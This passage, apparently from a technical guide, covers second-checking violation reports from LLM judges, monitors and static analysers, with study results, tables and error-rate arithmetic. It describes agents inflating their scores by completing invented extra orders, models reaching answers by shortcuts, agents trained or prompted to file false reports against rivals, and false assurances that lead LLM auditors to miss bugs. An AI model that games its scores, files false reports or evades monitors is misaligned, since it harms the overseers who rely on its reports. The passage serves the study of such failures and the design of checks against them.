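| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two known actions | Log and state changes | 6 | 1 (3%) |
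| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | Log | 11 | 3 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | Log and state changes | 9 | 1 (3%) |
| Two fixed rules | Two known actions | Log | 14 | 1 (3%) |

The extra evidence doubled the number of honest failures that the 8B model flagged and reduced the number of exploits that Gemini caught. Gemini separated exploits from honest failures better overall, but with only 14 exploits the estimates are uncertain. The fixed rules had an advantage because they encode the same two definitions as the labels.

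Exploits were rare in a further 300 runs by a weaker agent. The agent made only four attempts, leaving aside nine runs with an exploit that the prompts did not name. With the first prompt and all the evidence, the 8B model flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. Nearly all the failures had a score below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores can't explain the alarms. Even if the model had caught all four attempts, 116 of its 120 reports would have been false.

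### An accurate alarm with a false explanation

In that unnamed exploit, the agent adds orders that are not part of the task and completes them. If it has completed two of the four required orders, its score is 50%. Adding and completing two extra orders raises the score to four out of six, or 67%, with no progress on the task.

Kezendirane tested this with 25 scripted exploits and 25 honest failures that had the same number of unfinished orders. Gemini flagged none of the exploits with either prompt. Most of its explanations mentioned the work on extra orders, but it did not treat this work as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

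With the first prompt and the plain log, the 8B model flagged all 25 exploits and no honest failure. It always cited the event in which the agent added the extra orders, but it always claimed that the agent had *removed* required orders. A second checker who tested only that explanation would have dismissed all 25 genuine violations. The checker should therefore ask whether the event happened as described, and then whether the cited event breaks the rule for some other reason. Here, recalculating the score without the extra orders would have answered the second question.

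The 8B model did worse when it also received the list of state changes. It still caught every exploit, but it wrongly flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures. All the exploits came from one script, so the results may not carry over to other unfamiliar exploits.

### A judge that misses more than it over-reports

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found the opposite pattern from the booking agent's judge. Their judge read written solutions to science problems, but its task was similar because it had to assess how a model reached its answer. A solution is a shortcut if the model gets the right answer by replacing the step that the problem is meant to test. One problem gives the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. A model estimated their size from the sixth root and tried nearby numbers until a sequence worked.

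Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields labelled 300 solutions without seeing any model's verdict. The researchers compared these labels with the majority vote of three language models. If one of the three had written the solution, it did not vote, and the panel reported a shortcut only when the other two agreed that there was one.

The panel wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean, and missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts had confirmed. Of its 95 reports, 63 were correct, so precision was 66% and recall was 61%. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so precision would probably be lower in an ordinary sample with fewer shortcuts.

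Many misses occurred because the text looked like a derivation. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier, single-model version of the judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. The same judge also raised false alarms by treating honest errors as fabrications and complete case-by-case arguments as brute-force enumeration. In two false alarms, the model behaved oddly because the problem was faulty and had no valid solution.

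The reported rate of misconduct also depends partly on how strict the judging model is. On the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 reported shortcuts in 46.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 reported them in about 26%.

The nature of the rules may also explain why the two studies differ. The booking agent's judge looked mainly for omissions, which are easy to allege at almost any point in a conversation, whereas the panel looked for shortcuts, which a convincing argument can hide. This difference affects how much a second check can achieve, because such a check examines only the violations that were reported. A perfect check of the booking judge's 159 reports would remove 121 false alarms and leave four violations unfound. For the panel's 95 reports, it would remove 32 false alarms but leave 40 shortcuts unfound.

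### Reports from competing agents

An agent may benefit from reporting another agent even if the report is false. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated this in three settings, where agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. In each setting, agents could report others for breaking the rules. The researchers meant half of the agents to behave badly, and either trained them on bad advice and insecure code or gave them one of three prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit order to misuse reports.

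At first, the system removed any agent that was reported. Bad agents filed false reports against competitors. The specially trained bad agents did this too, although their training data had nothing to do with reporting. With these agents, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, presumably because overfishing by others also harmed them.

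The researchers then had a small language model verify each report. It received the rules, the reason for the report and the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds, and the system removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. They also tested two extensions. One removed any agent whose report failed verification. The other gave each agent a reputation and penalized each false report more heavily than the last.

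The table gives results for four of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. A score of 1 means the system removed agents no more accurately than chance, and higher scores are better.

| Setting and bad agents | Remove everyone reported | Verify first | Verify and remove false reporters | Verify with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.93 |
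| Chatbots, trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 2.39 |
| Advertising, trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| Fishing, ordered to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 2.23 |

Ye and Steinhardt write that verification improved the score in all 12 combinations, but their published figures show an improvement in 11 and an unchanged score of 0.92 in the last row. Verification alone lets a false reporter try again in the next round without penalty. Removing false reporters discourages this, but it punishes honest agents for a single mistake, and in one combination the result was worse than random.

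Using reputation to decide which reports to verify is a compromise. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The system verifies the accusation once this score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. Under a penalty factor of 3, one false report lowers the reporter's reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The drawback is that a genuine violation may go unchecked if the reporter has a poor reputation, at least until others also report the accused. A second checker can use a reporter's record to decide which reports to examine first, but shouldn't treat a poor record as evidence that a report is false.

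These scores measure whether the system removed the right agents, not whether the reports were correct. An agent counted as bad if it broke a rule at any time in the simulation, so removing such an agent because of a false report still counted as a success. A language model decided which agents had broken a rule. Its labels agreed with a stronger model's on 81–89% of agents, but nobody compared them with a large set of human labels.

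### How to check a report about conduct

A report about conduct should cite the offending message or tool call, but a citation does not make the report reliable. In Kezendirane's study, the 8B model raised many false alarms even though both prompts included a request for the relevant events.

If a program can check part of a rule, it should do so first. For the confirmation rule, a program can find every call that changes something and the customer's messages before it. If there is no such call, the rule did not apply. If there is a call but no earlier message from the customer about that flight, the customer did not confirm. Only the remaining cases need someone to decide whether a reply such as "sounds good" referred to the flight and price that the agent booked.

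*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a similar check on customer-service agents. For some reported errors, such as an unnecessary tool call, a program compared the agent's actions with those the task required. It found at least one extra action in more than 89% of the reported cases. This supports the reports but doesn't fully confirm them, because the extra action may not be the one the judge objected to.

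Other errors, such as an invented policy, had no automatic check. People reviewed 150 of the judge's assessments and found 89.3% correct. They also reviewed all 131 cases in which an agent completed its task but broke a rule, and put the judge's precision at 92–95%. So the booking study's 24% does not apply to every judge. But reviewers usually know what a judge reported, which can make them more likely to agree with it.

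Blind labelling keeps earlier judgements from influencing the reviewer. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a reviewer checked 100 cases using the policies, requests, tool calls and other facts from the session, without seeing the existing labels or any model's judgement. A reviewer still needs all the facts that decide the case, which may include access rules that do not appear in the log.

The sample should include cases the judge did not report, and it should cover each rule separately. If 20 randomly chosen reports about one rule all turn out to be false, the judge's precision for that rule is probably below about 14%, even if its overall precision is much higher. The error rates measured from the sample can also help correct violation totals.

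Replacing the human labellers with more language models may introduce the same kind of error. The three models that labelled runs for Hua and colleagues agreed with the final verdict of two people on 24 of 30 sampled runs, but they missed four of the five violations and reported two that the people had rejected, so kappa was 0.14. The two people had agreed with each other on 27 runs before discussing their differences, with a kappa of 0.52. A meta-verifier like the one used for proofs would also need testing against human labels before anyone relied on it to dismiss reports about agents.

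If a judge's reports are used in training, people should label new samples throughout training. In the booking study, the auditor's number of false confirmation reports more than doubled during training, so a sample from the beginning would have greatly underestimated the problem.

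## Confirming, dismissing or leaving a report open

After the checks, someone has to confirm the report, dismiss it or leave it open. One real execution that breaks the requirement is enough to confirm it, but dismissing it requires an argument that covers every possible execution.

Suppose someone reports that some file makes a program crash. A checker tries 1,000 files, and the program reads them all without crashing. The report is still undecided, because a file the checker didn't try could crash the program.

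If a report is about one past event, for example that an agent cancelled a certain booking on Tuesday without asking, reading an authentic and complete log to the end can dismiss the report as firmly as it can confirm it. If the log has gaps, the missing part may contain the agent's question and the customer's answer. The checker should therefore first establish whether the report claims that something happened or that it can happen.

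### A convincing dismissal that was wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes a static analyser's warning that an Android audio driver might write past the end of an array. The array has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The driver reads a length from the user, returns an error if the length is above 16, stores it in a variable n and then uses a loop to write to places 1 to n − 1. The length check seems to rule out a write past the end, because if n is at most 16, the last place written is 15.

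However, the length is a 64-bit number and n holds only 32 bits. A user can supply −4,294,967,279, which passes the check because it is below 16. Truncating it to 32 bits leaves 17, so the driver writes to index 16, which is outside the array. A language-model filter and people who reviewed the warning by hand had both missed this bug. The vendor has patched it, which confirms that it is real.

### Letting an analyser decide

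For each warning, EVIDENT, the tool presented in the same paper, uses the language model to write a harness that sets up the driver's surroundings and calls the suspicious code. Frama-C/Eva, a sound static analyser, then works out which values the variables can take and whether the error can occur, so the verdict doesn't come from the model.

The model could still hide a bug by writing too narrow a harness, such as one that limits the user-supplied length to values between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore requires every numeric input to range over all values of its type, and checks that nothing in the harness narrows that range before the driver's own code starts. It also checks that the analyser follows every step of the warning's route to the suspicious operation. Like the harness guards for curl and libuv, these checks send a faulty harness back to the model for repair.

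EVIDENT removes a warning only if the harness passes the checks and the analyser rules out the error. If the analyser finishes but can't rule out the error, the result is "still a bug", which is misleading because nothing has confirmed the bug. If there is no acceptable harness or no usable analysis, the result is "unresolved". Both results leave the warning undecided.

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, a system in which the language model makes the final decision:

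| Language model | False alarms removed by EVIDENT | Bugs removed by EVIDENT | False alarms removed by BugLens | Bugs removed by BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 (63.8%) | 0 | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 (48.8%) | 0 | 28 | 4 |

The researchers also tried Codex, a general coding agent, with GPT-5.5 and access to the full kernel source. It correctly dismissed 124 false alarms but also dismissed 18 real bugs. When they told it to prioritize not missing bugs and to keep a warning when in doubt, it still dismissed 11 real bugs.

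BugLens with GPT-5.5 has a higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT (76.5% against 71%), but a false alarm left for review lowers accuracy as much as a lost bug does. A team that used EVIDENT instead would review 25 more false alarms and keep 14 more bugs, which is fewer than two extra false alarms per extra bug kept.

In further experiments with GPT-5.5, when the model was free to choose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the system removed 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs, eight of them because a range was too narrow. When the model instead received the finished harness and the analyser's output and made the final decision, it removed 98 false alarms, four fewer than the full system, and also four real bugs. In three of those four cases, it made a mistake about how C handles integers, the kind of detail the analyser had already worked out.

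No bugs were missed, but with only 40 bugs, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from the same detector. The researchers also developed their checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different language model had written those harnesses. The analyser's proof applies only to the harness, and while the checks catch common ways in which a harness can leave out a bug, they don't prove that it leaves out nothing.

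This caution leaves many false alarms open. With GPT-5.5, 58 of the 160 remained. In 22 of these, the code contained the necessary safety check, but the analyser wasn't precise enough to use it. In 21, the harness relied on simplified models of other functions, which left out conditions the real functions guarantee.

### Solving the conditions on a path

Other systems give the language model more influence over a dismissal. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA, which tests whether execution can follow the path described in a warning. A program extracts the conditions for reaching the end of that path. A language model works out which values the variables in those conditions can have, then translates the conditions and possible values into a query for Z3, a program that determines whether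 a set of conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, LLM4PFA dismisses the warning.

One of their examples comes from the Linux kernel. CodeQL, a static analyser, warned that the kernel might use a pointer p that is null, meaning that it points to no data. The conditions are:

- p is null, as the warning claims.
- Two flags are both true only if p is not null.
- The kernel uses p only if both flags are true.

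An execution could reach the error only if both flags were true and p were null and not null at the same time. This is impossible, so the warning is a false alarm.

A contradiction among a path's conditions is a valid reason to dismiss a report, because it rules out every execution that follows the path. But Z3 solves only the conditions it receives, so if the model gives a variable too small a range, or the list of conditions is wrong, Z3 can correctly find a contradiction that doesn't exist in the program. EVIDENT reduces this risk by having the analyser read the driver's code directly.

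Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA on 364 warnings from the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Libav. It removed 72% to 96% of the false alarms, depending on the type of bug, and wrongly dismissed three of the 45 real bugs. They traced one of these wrong dismissals to conditions that the system had extracted incorrectly. A simpler version of the system kept that bug, but only because the solver failed.

All 45 real bugs in the sample concerned null pointers, and LLM4PFA removed 72% of the false alarms of that type. It removed 86% and 96% for two other types of warning, but the sample had no real bugs of those types, so a filter that dismissed every such warning would have made no mistakes. The comparison with EVIDENT is also weak, because the difference between LLM4PFA's three misses in 45 bugs and EVIDENT's none in 40 could be due to chance, and the two studies used different warnings and models. The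 better evidence for EVIDENT is that the other systems missed bugs when tested on the same 200 warnings.

### Dismissing only when certain

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on a language model's judgement but is designed to make it cautious. One model reports suspicious places in a program, and a second may reject a report only if it is completely certain that the report is false. The second model checks whether input can reach the place and whether the existing safety checks work. If the place is right but the description is wrong, it corrects the description and keeps the report. This rule would have saved the 25 genuine reports about added orders, in which the monitor always cited the right event but misdescribed it.

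They tested the system on 40 known bugs from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated bug-finding systems. The second model kept 96 reports and dismissed 938. The system found 36 of the bugs, and the second model had classified 35 of them correctly. It had dismissed the other one. The system still found that bug because it uses dismissed reports as starting points for fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs.

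The figure of 35 out of 36 excludes the four bugs that the system never found, and the paper doesn't establish whether the second model dismissed reports about any of them. A model that is "certain" about 938 of 1,034 reports is also using a looser standard than proof. But when the researchers removed this check, the system found only 30 bugs because false reports used up the available time, so leaving every report open can also lose genuine violations. As a compromise, teams that can't prove their dismissals can take a report off the reviewers' list and keep fuzzing in the background, using few resources.

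### Which claims a language model checks

A second checker usually sees the first verifier's findings, and often notes on why they may be wrong, such as "the caller has already checked the length". If a note is incorrect, a checker that defers to it will repeat the mistake. *Trusting the Tool* measured how language models treat correct and incorrect notes when looking for security bugs.

The researchers used pairs of functions from real projects, one version with a bug and one after the fix. They wrote an analyser that notes which conditions protect each risky operation and which protection is missing. The models then audited the same functions under six conditions:

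- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about the operations affected by the fix
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance, which claims that the check missing from the faulty version is there
- a false alarm, which claims that the fixed version lacks a check

A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the function. The study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

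Showing all the true notes to deepseek-chat, one of the models, hardly helped: its accuracy changed by two percentage points, which could be chance. The model found 75% of the faulty functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, it correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions, compared with 67% with true notes, which is the opposite of the effect the alarms' claims suggest.

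The researchers registered a prediction internally before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them six points away from "vulnerable". In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of bugs found, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

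Judging by the models' answers, this may be because a note that a check is missing sends the model to look for it in the code, where it usually finds it, while a note that the check exists gives the model a reason not to look. By an automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. One of the 11 models, qwen-plus, did the opposite, disputing false assurances more often than false alarms.

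These models tended to check alarms, which is partly reassuring for secondary verification because a violation report is an alarm. The greater danger is that they will accept a false reason for dismissing the report. The network dossiers fit this pattern, since the models that accepted every altered dossier were judging claims of success.

A prompt that told deepseek-chat to treat assurances as unverified raised its accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But on new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. The researchers got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate call, then showing the auditor which notes the code contradicted. On 141 new functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance.

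In a test related to this step, deepseek-chat correctly refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, but it also refuted 45% of the *true* concerns. A true concern here means only that the function itself lacks some protection, so many of them would not be bugs. Even so, a model that rejects nearly half of the true concerns shouldn't dismiss reports by itself. It is safer to have the model test each reason for dismissal separately, and to keep the report open if any necessary reason fails.

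### What makes a second checker independent

A second opinion adds little if it repeats the first one's mistake. The audio driver shows how this can happen even when one checker is a person and the other a language model. Both could see a check next to the loop, but the decisive fact, the type of the number, was elsewhere in the code. The second checker should therefore collect the evidence from its source instead of relying on the first checker's excerpt.

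Checking with a different method also helps, because it may not repeat the first method's mistake. A language model can misread integer arithmetic every time, while an analyser computes it by fixed rules. But the analyser can't determine some things, such as what a customer meant by "sounds good", so the method should suit the fact in dispute.

Using a different model is the easiest change, but may achieve the least. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services and compared tests written by a coding agent with tests from separate verifiers. A verifier that started without the agent's conversation found more faults than the agent's own tests did, and a verifier from another provider did no better. The study is small and is about finding faults rather than checking reports, but it suggests that shared context can matter more than a shared model. They also cite an experiment by Knight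 and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

Independence also depends on who controls the checker. Sion and April argue that a coding agent's own workflow should not start, configure or stop the verifier of its software, and that the verifier should not gain from a passing result. In a second check, a developer with a deadline would like the report to be false, while a bug hunter paid for each confirmed finding would like it to be true.

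One way to weaken such interests is to hide from the checker what depends on the answer. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared the criticisms in AI-written reviews of research papers with those of the official reviewers. Every match affected some AI system's score, so an auditor, GPT-5.4 Pro, checked 191 proposed matches from worksheets about the individual matches, without using the systems' scores. Similarly, the second checker of a violation report doesn't need to know whether confirming it would delay a product.

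Two runs of this auditor agreed on 96.9% of the labels. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but people also reviewed a sample of the cases where the auditor agreed with the original match. The most common matching error, at 59%, was treating a criticism as equivalent to a broader one that included additional demands. Violation reports can also combine several claims, so the checker should give each claim its own result.

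### Human review

People also defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. This is another reason for a judge's report to cite the offending step.

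Over-reliance also falls when people have to decide before they see the system's recommendation. A reviewer could first receive the rule, the flagged step and the surrounding evidence, write down a verdict, and only then read the judge's reasons, which may still help the reviewer notice something they missed. In a development test, the same order raised a language model's accuracy under false assurances by only five points.

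The law requires more than one reviewer for some decisions. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

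Under this rule, one unconvinced reviewer is enough to prevent action. This is consistent with the caution about dismissing software warnings, because leaving a report open has different effects in the two cases. An open software warning takes up some of a developer's time, but if police acted on an open face match, they might stop an innocent person. A reviewer's doubt doesn't prove that the face belongs to someone else, so the match can stay undecided, but nobody may treat the person as identified in the meantime.

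The Act doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may see the first reviewer's answer. Hiding it would be sensible, as in blind labelling, but two people looking at the same blurred picture can still make the same mistake. A second photograph, or evidence of where the person was at the time, could help more than a third reviewer.

### One report from start to finish

In an invented case, a hotel's AI agent answers messages on the hotel's website. One of its rules is: "Do not reveal a guest's room number or dates of stay, directly or indirectly, to anyone else without the guest's written consent." On 3 March, a website visitor writes that she is meeting a guest, Anna Berg, and asks how to reach her. The agent replies that Ms Berg is on extension 4127.

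An LLM judge reports that the agent broke this rule by giving out the guest's phone number and departure date, and that it regularly gives out such details. The second checker splits this report into three claims: the agent's reply about the extension broke the rule, the agent revealed the departure date, and it does such things regularly.

The report identifies the conversation, the agent's message and the versions of the rule, the agent and the judge. Instead of using the judge's excerpt, the checker gets the complete conversation from the website's server. It contains two messages from the agent, and neither mentions a departure date. The date appears only in a reply from the booking system, which the agent read but did not pass on. The checker can therefore dismiss the second claim as a verifier error.

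**Applicability.** The rule was in force on 3 March. It makes an exception for written consent, which the hotel stores in the booking system or in a folder at the front desk. The checker looks in both places and finds none. The judge also assumed that the visitor was not Ms Berg. The hotel asks her, and she confirms that a colleague wrote the message.

The judge's explanation fails because the rule doesn't mention phone numbers. According to a note in the agent's documentation, extensions don't reveal room numbers either, which would be a reason to dismiss the first claim. The checker compares the note with the hotel's telephone list and finds that every extension is a 4 followed by the room number, so the agent had indirectly revealed that Ms Berg was in room 127. The note was written before the hotel replaced its telephones. The checker corrects the judge's explanation and keeps the claim.

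To replay the exchange, the checker restores the same version of the agent and the same data on a test system, then sends the visitor's message 20 times with different seeds. The agent never gives out the extension. This doesn't affect the first claim, because the server's record shows what happened on 3 March. The checker can't dismiss the third claim either, because 20 clean runs are compatible with a disclosure rate of up to about 14%.

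The requirement may be inconvenient, but it isn't flawed. A competent receptionist could comply with it as written by offering to put the call through without naming the extension.

**Human review.** Two employees receive the rule, the conversation and the telephone list. They don't see the judge's report or each other's answers. Both conclude that the agent indirectly revealed the room number. The checker then records the results:

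| Claim | Result | Deciding evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply about the extension broke the rule | Genuine violation | The server's copy, the telephone list and Ms Berg's answer | Written consent from before the message |
| The agent revealed her departure date | Error of the verifier; dismissed | The complete server copy, which has no such message | Proof that the server's copy is incomplete |
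| The agent regularly reveals such details | Undecided | 20 replays without a disclosure | A similar message in another log |

The record also contains the three versions, the date and the reviewers' names. The developers remove the extensions from the agent's data and correct the note. The judge's maintainers change its prompt so that the judge distinguishes what an agent has read from what the agent has sent.

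### When to stop checking

The checker can stop working on the third claim and leave it open. Around 300 clean replays would lower the upper limit on the disclosure rate to about 1%, but the developers are removing the extensions whatever the result, so more replays of this message would not change what anyone does.

More generally, another check is worth making if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the check corrects a wrong decision, L is the loss that this correction would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs €30 and a wrong decision would cost €3,000, the check pays for itself if it has more than a 1% chance of correcting a mistake.

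Rough estimates of p are often enough to choose between checks. If a model has given the same answer five times, asking it the same question again has a p close to zero. Looking at the telephone list had a much higher p, because the dismissal depended on a note that nobody had tested. If no feasible check passes this test and the report is neither confirmed nor disproved, it stays undecided.

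## Measuring the errors of the second check

A second check can keep a false report or dismiss a genuine one. How much either error matters depends on what the first check reports and on how common violations are, so a team has to measure the two checks together.

### Two checks in sequence

Suppose a share π of all cases contain a genuine violation. The first check has a recall of r₁ and a false-alarm rate of f₁, which is the share of clean cases it reports. The second check keeps a share r₂ of the genuine reports and a share f₂ of the false ones. Out of N cases, this leaves N × π × r₁ × r₂ genuine reports and N × (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ false ones. For the two checks together:

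recall = r₁ × r₂

precision = π r₁ r₂ / (π r₁ r₂ + (1 − π) f₁ f₂)

Since r₂ is at most 1, the second check can only keep or lower the recall of the first.

Take 1,000 cases with 20 genuine violations, a first check with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and a second check that keeps 95% of genuine reports and 10% of false ones. On average:

| | Genuine reports | False reports | Precision | Recall |
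|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 90% |
| After the second check | 17.1 | 9.8 | 64% | 85.5% |

Despite the first check's apparent accuracy, 98 of its 116 reports are false because there are 49 clean cases for every violation. The second check removes about 88 of these false reports and about one genuine report.

Odds make it easier to see which numbers matter. The odds that a random case contains a violation are 1 to 49. The first check multiplies them by r₁/f₁ = 9 and the second by r₂/f₂ = 9.5, which gives 85.5 to 49, or a probability of 64%. Halving f₂ would double these odds, while raising r₂ from 95% to 100% would increase them by only about 5%.

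### Errors that both checks share

The rate f₂ applies to false reports, and testing the second check on ordinary clean cases can give a very different number. The first check wrongly flagged the 98 clean cases in the example, and the second may wrongly flag them for the same reasons. If the second check keeps half of the 98, 49 false reports remain and precision is only 26%.

A test on all the clean cases could miss this. Suppose the second check would flag 49 of the 98 clean cases that the first check reported, and 49 of the other 882. Its false-alarm rate across all 980 clean cases is still 10%, but its rate on the 98 that the first check reported is 50%. The team therefore has to measure f₂ on reports that the first check got wrong.

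The damage is greatest when violations are rare:

| Genuine violations per 1,000 cases | Precision after the first check | After a second check that keeps 10% of false reports | After one that keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69% | 96% | 81% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 64% | 26% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 15% | 3.3% |

Precision measured on a test set with many violations is a poor guide to precision on a system that rarely breaks its rules. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better, provided the new cases are about as difficult.

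### Which cases to sample

The team doesn't know the true answers in practice, so people have to label a sample. If they look only at confirmed reports, they learn the precision and nothing about recall. In the example, the 20 genuine violations end up in three places:

| Second check's decision | Cases | Genuine violations among them | What a sample shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 27 | 17 | How many confirmed reports are false |
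| Dismissed | 89 | 1 | How many genuine reports the second check rejected |
| None, because the first check reported nothing | 884 | 2 | How many violations the first check missed |

Reports left open need their own sample. If the fraction sampled differs between groups, each sampled case has to be weighted by the number of cases it represents. For example, if the sample includes 100 of the 884 unreported cases, each violation found among them counts as about nine.

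Two rates for dismissals are easy to confuse. In the example, about 1% of the dismissed reports are genuine, but the second check dismissed 5% of the genuine reports. The team can measure the first rate from a sample of dismissals. To get the second, it also has to estimate the total number of genuine reports.

Error rates measured on small samples are also uncertain. EVIDENT dismissed none of 40 genuine reports, but by the same calculation as for clean replays, its false-dismissal rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 genuine reports with none dismissed.

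Unreported cases are the hardest to sample because violations are rare among them. If people label 100 of the 884, they have a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two missed violations. If they find none, there could still be about 25 missed violations, which would make overall recall about 40% instead of 85.5%.

Teams should sample these cases anyway, because a check that reports nothing can look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes LLM judges for agents that carry out transactions in conversations. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so a second check would have had no reports to examine, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

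### Planting cases with known answers

A team can avoid some of this labelling by planting cases whose answers it knows. For genuine reports, it can insert a fault into a working system, let the first verifier report it and see whether the second check confirms the report. For false ones, it can reuse old reports that turned out to be wrong. Invented false reports are less useful because they may be much easier to recognise than the ones that fooled the first verifier. The checker shouldn't be able to tell the planted cases from the ordinary ones.

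*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses planted cases to test neural network verifiers. It addresses a problem that arose at the 2023 competition, where the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every requirement in a benchmark of image classifiers. No other tool could find a counterexample to contradict this result, which later proved to be unsound.

The researchers trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance, which served as planted counterexamples. The training kept the margin of each misclassification small and made the networks robust to ordinary attacks. A verifier's quick search for counterexamples would therefore probably fail, and the tool would have to attempt a proof. The researchers then ran stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample those attacks found, leaving 206. They also included examples without a planted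 counterexample so that developers could not assume every requirement was false.

A tool that reports a proof for any of the 206 cases must be wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou made this error 29 times. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the leading verifiers, each made it on the same ten cases with one of their search strategies. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither supported all the networks.

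The ten shared errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to calculate bounds. In some networks, a layer averages the values in a small window and then moves the window along. The library calculated the bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

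This example shows how two checks can fail together. Suppose someone had reported one of these violations without a usable counterexample, and a second checker had run both tools. Both would have "proved" that no violation existed, and because the tools were developed separately and agreed, the checker would have dismissed a genuine report.

It also shows a limit of planted cases. The bug was found only because some of the networks used a window that moved by a different distance. Both tools would have passed a benchmark without such networks, however many counterexamples it contained.

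The benchmark was meant to improve the competition, and it has since become part of it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a version in its main track, with a published note that every requirement in it was false. Participants could therefore know the answers in advance, which mixing in other cases would have prevented, but a tool still needed a valid counterexample to earn points. The designers of another benchmark there, SAT ReLU, also knew every answer, because they had made it by turning 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles into neural networks.

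Known answers help only if the scoring uses them. The 2025 rules settled disagreements by asking for a counterexample, so a tool apparently lost points for a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. The organisers wrote that they would explore using the known answers as the reference in future.

### An agent verifier tested on 450 runs

*ARE* (2025), a study by Meta Superintelligence Labs, used planted and real cases to test a verifier of agents' work. The agents carried out tasks on a simulated phone, such as sending messages and booking rides. The verifier compared each agent's actions with the correct actions people had written down for that task.

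The verifier is mostly a program. It checks whether the agent used the right tools, whether its actions came in an allowed order and, where it matters, whether they came at the right time. Details such as the email being answered must match exactly. A language model checks only the parts that can be worded in different ways, such as the text of a message.

The researchers first altered correct sequences of actions in ways they knew would either preserve or spoil the result, and checked the verifier's verdicts. They point out that this catches only the mistakes they anticipated and that the altered sequences may not resemble what agents really do, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. For comparison, they gave all the actions and criteria to a plain LLM judge using the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

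The structured verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, against 0.53 and 0.83 for the plain judge. Here a "positive" is apparently a run that the verifier accepts, since the researchers write that the plain judge accepted runs too readily. Anyone interested in violation reports needs the rates for rejected runs. The published figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were successful, which gives approximately:

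| | Accepted runs that were successful | Successful runs accepted | Rejected runs that had failed | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 53% | 83% | 90% | 67% |
| Structured verifier | 99% | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

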